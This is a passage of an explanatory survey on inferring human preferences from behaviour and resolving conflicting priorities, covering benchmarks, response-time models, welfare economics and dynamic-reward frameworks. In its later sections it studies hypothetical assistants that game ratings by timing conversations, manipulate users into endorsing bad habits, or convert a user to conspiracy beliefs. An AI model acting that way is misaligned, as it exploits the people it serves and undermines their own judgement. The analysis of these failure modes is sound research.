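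To rule out the reversed explanation, we need only assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because they concern what counts as rational and can't come from observation alone. It is unclear how many of these assumptions we need. In his 2020 essay, Armstrong describes an optimistic case in which a few labelled examples of biases let an algorithm make sense of psychology papers and fiction, and so learn the rest. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are so entangled in the brain that a few examples aren't enough, and the algorithm makes large errors wherever it lacks labels.

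Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a learner with the wrong model of human bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, they assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the learner knows the goal in some tasks. Economists use known goals in a similar way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a server in a game who earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Knowing these payoffs makes it easier to infer the server's beliefs.

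Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the learned planner was a neural network, and its inaccuracies worsened the estimates more than learning improved them. Better networks may have reduced this problem since 2019. The assumption that people plan in the same way is harder to fix, because a deadline could change how someone plans as well as what they want.

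Any model of human planning will be imperfect, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort what is inferred from behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the inferred reward improved consistently as the model came closer to the person's real behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the conclusions become wrong. Learning from behaviour may therefore still work, but any claim about what someone wants depends partly on assumptions about their mistakes.

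### Rewards that change over time

If the reward can change at every step, even a learner that assumes rational behaviour faces a similar problem. One reward that always fits is

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a given s)

which scores each action by the log of how likely the agent is to take it at that moment. For the reader at leisure, it gives the thorough answer −0.22 (log 0.8) and the brief one −1.61 (log 0.2). On the platform, it gives them −2.30 and −0.11. This reproduces the choices perfectly, but it merely restates them, and it has no score for an answer that the reader has never seen.

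*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* looks for the reward that changes as few times as possible. The algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards, extending an interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour. When that fails, it records a switch and begins a new interval. The paper proves that this method finds the smallest possible number of switches without searching every combination.

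They tested it on a simulated agent that moved around a grid of 25 squares for 50 steps, with a reward that changed five times. When the algorithm had the agent's exact action probabilities, it found every switch. When it had to estimate them from recorded runs, it needed a great many:

| Recorded runs | Average number of switches found | Agreement with the true intervals (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
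| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With less data, more rewards are compatible with the behaviour, so the algorithm can explain it with fewer switches. If the algorithm reports no change, the person's priorities may have been stable, or there may have been too little data to detect a change. An assistant is likely to face this ambiguity because it won't have eight million observations of the same situation.

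It is reasonable to assume few switches when someone finishes one errand and starts another, and the goal-switching algorithms described earlier rely on a similar assumption that goals tend to last. The assumption is less reasonable for someone who slowly gets tired. Their weights change a little at every step, and the algorithm would represent this as a few sudden jumps or miss it completely.

### Values and surface features

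A learner that has learned the wrong feature can also infer a shift in priorities where there was none. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that learned "prefers family medicine" would recommend the wrong doctors. If the patient then chose a surgeon who explained things well, the assistant might conclude that their priorities had changed.

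The benchmark tests what language models learn from such coincidences. A model first sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, who always picks the option that combines one value with one surface feature. For example, the user might always prefer an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then predicts a choice in which the pairs are swapped, so that avoiding harm comes with informal writing. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value.

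The nine models averaged 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Explicitly telling models to follow the underlying value raised the average to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. Scores also varied by value, reaching 0.51 when the user favoured tradition.

The value and the surface feature explain the user's earlier choices equally well, so those choices can't show which one the user cares about. The benchmark measures which one a model's predictions follow in that situation, so these scores don't mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. Giving the models 40 examples helped no more than giving them 5, because every example paired the value with the same surface feature. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. In their checks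 with people, participants usually recognised which option went with which value, but the researchers had told them what to look for, so the checks don't show what people would infer from the choices alone.

All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The preference for surface features is still a concern for personal assistants, because real choices often involve such coincidences.

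### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

The assistant would learn more from one choice between a surgeon who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't than from another 40 family doctors. Similarly, a system could ask the reader how thorough and how useful each answer seems, separately from which one they want. If the long answer seems just as useful on the platform but the reader still doesn't want it, a changed weight is more likely. If it seems less useful there, the feature has probably changed. Repeating the same questions in each setting, as in the tests of stability described earlier, would help show whether the reader has simply become less consistent.

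Comparing what people do with what they approve of could provide evidence about their mistakes. In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests that a person's preferences stay the same whether they act or give approval, while many of their biases differ. A gap between action and approval would then be a sign of bias. Martin's suggestion is another normative assumption, though. People may approve of reading long answers because it sounds respectable, in which case their approval would be biased.

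Response times can show how strong a preference is. In the drift-diffusion model, people decide faster when one option has a bigger lead. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and the thresholds are at ½ and −½. An option with a lead of 4 wins 98.2% of the time, and one with a lead of 6 wins 99.8% of the time. It would take many choices to tell these two leads apart, but the average decision takes about 31% less time with the larger one. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that for linear rewards, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when response times are added.

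*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses the same model to derive a simple formula:

lead = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time)

where a choice counts as 1 for the first option and −1 for the second. The researchers trained a GPT-2 model to predict a new person's choices from a few examples. On simulated people unlike those in its training data, response times raised its accuracy from 69% to 88%. They also tested it on 42 real people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would get one food from the chosen pair at random. With 16 examples from people the model had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 63% to 71%. With only 4 examples, it rose from 58% to 61%.

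The researchers also conclude that choices alone are fundamentally insufficient for adapting to new people, but their proof covers only a single-layer network that must convert a summary of the choices into weights by one fixed linear rule. If the options vary enough, ordinary logistic regression can recover the weights from choices, apart from the consistency factor β.

Response times could separate that factor from the weights, but the formula doesn't do so, because it assumes that everyone decides at the same threshold. Suppose an option has a lead of 1 and a person becomes more cautious, raising their threshold from ½ to 1. They now pick the better option 88% of the time instead of 73%, and take more than three times as long. From the choices alone, their weights seem to have doubled. According to the formula, they seem to have halved. In fact, only the threshold changed. If B is the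 threshold and v is the lead, then

log-odds of the choice = 2Bv

(average choice) / (average response time) = v/B

Here the first is 2 and the second is 1, so B and v must both be 1. A learner that estimates the threshold can therefore distinguish caution from a stronger preference, as long as the amount of noise stays the same.

The formula still can't distinguish a changed weight from a changed feature, because both change the lead in the same way. It would also make a slow reader appear to have weak preferences, since a person comparing two AI responses may spend most of the time reading. A reader on the platform who lowers their threshold to catch a train would choose faster, and so would seem to care more about both thoroughness and brevity.

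## Which priorities an AI system should follow when they conflict

A man asks his AI assistant at eight in the morning to plan a week of healthy dinners. At ten that night, he ignores the lentil soup on the plan and tells the assistant to order a burger and a milkshake. Even if the assistant correctly predicted this from his habits, it still has to decide whether to place the order, question it or suggest something else, and better predictions of his choices can't determine which it should do.

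### Looking for an underlying preference

One approach is to assume that the man has a steady preference about food and that one of his requests misreports it. Perhaps he was too tired to care at night or was trying to sound virtuous in the morning. The assistant should then estimate what he would want if he were well informed and had thought it through. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe several versions of this idea, such as correcting for false beliefs or inferring what people would want after longer reflection. They also favour giving more weight to decisions people spend longer on. If he spent twenty minutes on the meal plan and thirty seconds on the burger, the plan is better evidence of what he prefers.

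This works well when there is a clear mistake. If he thinks the milkshake is sugar-free, he would presumably want to know that it isn't. It is harder when he knows the relevant facts and still wants different things at different times. In the experiments on health and taste described earlier, a one-line instruction changed what people chose, but that doesn't show which of their choices were mistaken.

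Shard theory, a hypothesis about how brains acquire values, gives a reason to doubt that an underlying preference exists. It proposes that simple reward circuitry strengthens whatever thinking led to a reward, and that similar circumstances later activate the same thinking. In this view, a person's values consist of these learned pieces, or shards. Planning meals at the kitchen table might activate shards formed by praise and good test results, while lying on the sofa at night might activate shards formed by sugar and fat. If the theory is right, inconsistent choices would be a normal product of learning, and there would be no single utility function for an AI system to recover.

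But a person with one steady preference and poor self-control could behave the same way. A defender of underlying preferences can also point out that people often call their own choices mistakes. If the man regularly regrets his burgers, the assistant has some reason to treat them as errors, even if it can't rank everything he might eat. However, he expresses the regret in the morning, when he cares most about health.

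### Relying on choices that never conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes judging what is good for people by their choices when those choices agree, and drawing no conclusion when they conflict. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends this approach on the grounds that it needs no unverifiable assumptions about what people really want.

A choice situation is a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but has no bearing on how good the options are. Examples include which option is the default and when the person chooses. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. Then

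x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

In words, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

This ranking can't be circular as long as people always choose something from any set of options. Suppose it put soup above pizza, pizza above a burger and a burger above soup. If the man were offered all three, he would be unable to choose, because each would rank below another. P* also ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling a choice. If he sometimes picks the burger when soup is available, any rule that puts soup above the burger overrules that choice.

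The drawback of using only rankings that hold in every context is that many pairs of options stay unranked. Suppose a man prefers soup to either a hot or a cold burger in the morning, but prefers either burger to soup at night. At both times, he prefers the hot burger to the cold one. From that shared ranking, an AI assistant could determine that a burger should be delivered hot, but not whether to order a burger or soup.

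Adding contexts makes the problem worse, because fewer pairs of options are ranked the same way in all of them. If a person's ranking were random in each context, two rankings would match on half of all pairs, and five would match on only one pair in 16. Real priorities are more consistent than that, but people also vary in their answers to the same question. Someone who picks their preferred option 98% of the time has only a 13% chance of doing so 100 times in a row. A system therefore can't apply the rule directly to a record of choices. It first has to estimate which choices were mistakes, which brings back some of the guesswork the rule was meant to avoid.

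Bernheim and Rangel accept that some pairs of options will stay unranked. They discuss someone who prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation is weaker at a distance, while others would trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle which one to trust. An analyst may exclude some choices, such as those made in confusion, but has to justify doing so.

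Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that any such justification depends on a view of what is good for people, and that people's choices can't supply that view. Bernheim and Rangel can reply that their method works whichever choices the analyst decides to count, and that it shows exactly where two analysts disagree.

Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the option, because it changes the experience of eating. If the man is much hungrier at night, a burger then is a different option from a burger in the morning, so his two requests may not conflict and the assistant can follow both. If only the hour has changed, the requests conflict, and the rule doesn't settle which to follow. The assistant could ask him to decide, but in practice that favours whatever he wants when it asks.

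### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) instead have people judge which values are wiser in which contexts. They combine the judgements in a moral graph, a network of values connected by arrows.

First, a chatbot asks each participant how an AI system should answer a difficult question. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves, or about someone they admire. It then turns the answers into a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The card leaves out anything that is only a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open, but the value is in finding one that suits an intimate conversation.

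A language model then writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether each person became wiser. A wiser value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old value in that context. If most participants say the person became wiser, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context.

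Finally, PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, identifies the best-supported values. A value gets more credit for beating one that has beaten others. Suppose that for late dinners, people judge "keep to the plan" wiser than "enjoy the moment", and "look after yourself without punishing yourself" wiser than "keep to the plan". Keeping to the plan and looking after yourself have one win each, but with PageRank's usual settings they score 1.85 and 2.57 times as much as enjoying the moment. An assistant guided by the top value, looking after yourself, might suggest the burger without the milkshake.

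Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people, chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. They asked about abortion, a child who wouldn't do his homework, and the weapons used in the January 6 riot. The median participant took 15 minutes. The answers produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows with only one small cycle, which is impressive for such divisive subjects. Participants also saw their own value placed between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. The paper's abstract describes this as approval of the whole graph, which is a broader claim.

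GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to how persuasive the stories were. A stricter test would pair each story with an equally persuasive one in which the person makes the opposite change.

The trial also provides little evidence that the cards distinguish between contexts. When participants selected values that would be wise to apply to their question, they chose 38.2% of the cards from that question and 38.3% of the cards from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that values carry over to new situations. But an assistant that has to treat morning and night differently needs values that fit one context better than another. The percentages may be similar partly because the software favoured cards close to the participant's own value.

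It is also unclear why the man's dinner should depend on other people's idea of wisdom. One answer is that the graph can draw on relevant experience. Among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people voted, it rose in the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is only one example, but it is the result to expect if the method reflects experience instead of popularity. The definition of wisdom also doesn't require a crowd, so the man could build a small graph from his own judgements.

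Edelman and colleagues want to extend this work to thick models of value, which represent why a value matters and how it relates to other values. A system could then distinguish a lasting value from an impulse or an addiction. If a user says he wants to live healthily, an assistant would find out whether he cares about having energy and enjoying exercise or about improving his test results. The answer might remove much of his conflict, since an occasional burger may hardly affect what he means by health.

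They also argue that aligning the assistant isn't enough if the institutions around it have other aims. A delivery company that earns money on every order gains when the customer orders the burger, however well its software understands the customer. One of their proposals is an intermediary that pays companies for improving customers' lives by the customers' own standards. A gym, for instance, would earn money from its members' lasting vitality instead of their fees.

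Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the proposal describes a well-aligned system but gives no method for training one. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. But their examples show what a record of choices alone leaves out, and an assistant can ask a user what he means by health before the theory is complete.

### Following the norms of a role

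Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms instead of preferences. People's preferences change, conflict and depend on other people, and some are unacceptable. The norms should suit the system's role, and the people it affects should agree on them. RLHF already does something like this, because annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

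On this view, the right response to the man depends on what the assistant is for. A food delivery app might simply take the order, while a diabetes clinic's program might remind him of his plan and suggest a substitute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should aim to act like a good human assistant. It would be unsure what he wants and wouldn't assume that his morning preferences apply at night. It would admit that some choices are hard, and help him make an informed decision without claiming to know the best one. It would recognise that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request.

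Respect for the man's decision is a reason to place the order, while respect for his values may be a reason to question it. A critic could say that the conflict has merely moved from the man's priorities to the assistant's norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide what those norms should be. Still, norms have an advantage over guesses about what one person really wants, because people can discuss them in public and know in advance what to expect. Human roles already come with such norms, which is why a waiter doesn't comment on a customer's order but a personal trainer might. The man can also change the assistant's role by asking it to hold him to his plan.

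### When the system can choose the context

An assistant that knows how the man's priorities change can also decide when to ask him what he wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why this is a problem for context-dependent rewards. If R(s, c) is the reward for state s in context c, a system that cares about its total reward over time maximises

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ)

Suppose the man gives his night-time orders five stars and his morning meal plans three. The system can then increase its total rating by starting more conversations at night. The weights it learned may be accurate, and it can use them to identify the context in which he gives the highest ratings.

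Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that compare outcomes only within the same schedule of contexts. Such a system could prefer one night-time meal to another but would have no preference between talking at night and talking in the morning. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build one at scale.

A system can also change a person's priorities more permanently. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case much like the man's. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly and feel satisfied, which would have horrified her earlier self.

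To analyse such cases, they define a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). In an ordinary Markov decision process, one fixed reward function scores every step. In a DR-MDP, the score R_θ(s, a, s′) also depends on θ, the person's current state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, with probabilities

T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the next state of the world and the next state of mind. Someone then has to decide which θ should score each step.

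In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates the idea and scores the first theory at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's opinion at the time, showing him conspiracy theories earns a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, the highest-scoring strategy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

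Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose opinion counts | What the system does if Bob starts as a non-believer |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Converts him if there are more than two steps |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts | Bob's as it would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone |
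| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the system may not change how he develops | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of Bob the designer picks | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob | Leaves him alone |

The objectives that leave Bob alone fail in other cases. If he is already a believer when the system arrives, the initial-reward objective keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one, and both the initial-reward and natural-shifts objectives push him into poetry. A myopic system recommends clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose.

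Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a strategy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. From the allowed strategies, the system chooses one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, ParetoUD requires unanimity and often gives little guidance. The man's assistant could make the soup tastier, since he would approve of that at any hour, but it couldn't order the burger if his morning self would rather it did nothing.

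The mathematics alone isn't enough to distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems desirable. For instance, if the system offered Bob vegetables that he disliked at first and then came to love, many people would welcome its help. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

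### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations. They assume that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and propose five limits on how they do so:

- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should be able to look back without strongly wishing that things had gone differently.
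- Bounded influence: the system shouldn't change the person's preferences too much or too quickly.
- Epistemic integrity: the system shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment: when the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

To measure influence, they compare the person's expected preferences at time t with what those preferences would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two, the limits are

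Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B is the total influence budget and δ is the most the preferences may differ from the baseline at any one time.

Oddly, a modest, lasting improvement in the man's eating can use more of the budget than a short period of much worse eating. Suppose his weight on health would be 0.5 without the assistant. Raising it to 0.6 for 50 weeks uses 5 units of the budget, while lowering it to 0.1 for five weeks uses only 2. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast the weight changes, but it limits how far, so the weight could move the whole permitted amount in a single week. A limit on how much Δ changes from one week to the next would fix that.

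Some of the other limits wouldn't protect Alice, because if the assistant soothed her worries about health, her preferences would conflict less and she would endorse the result afterwards. Unless the assistant told her something false, her main protection would be the limit on influence, which depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline could be a human tutor in education and minimal intervention in some other settings. They recognise that a no-intervention baseline is a poor standard for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change. They leave the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the budget open, and they don't test the limits on a real system.

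They still argue for setting limits because no assistant can be neutral. Even the order in which it lists dinners can affect what the man comes to want. If developers don't decide how much influence is acceptable, the amount will depend on the system's training objective.

The timing of questions is one influence developers could limit now. The assistant could ask the man in the morning how to handle late orders, ask him again at night, and show him both answers. If his answers still conflict after that, the developers will have to choose a default, and they should tell him what it is.
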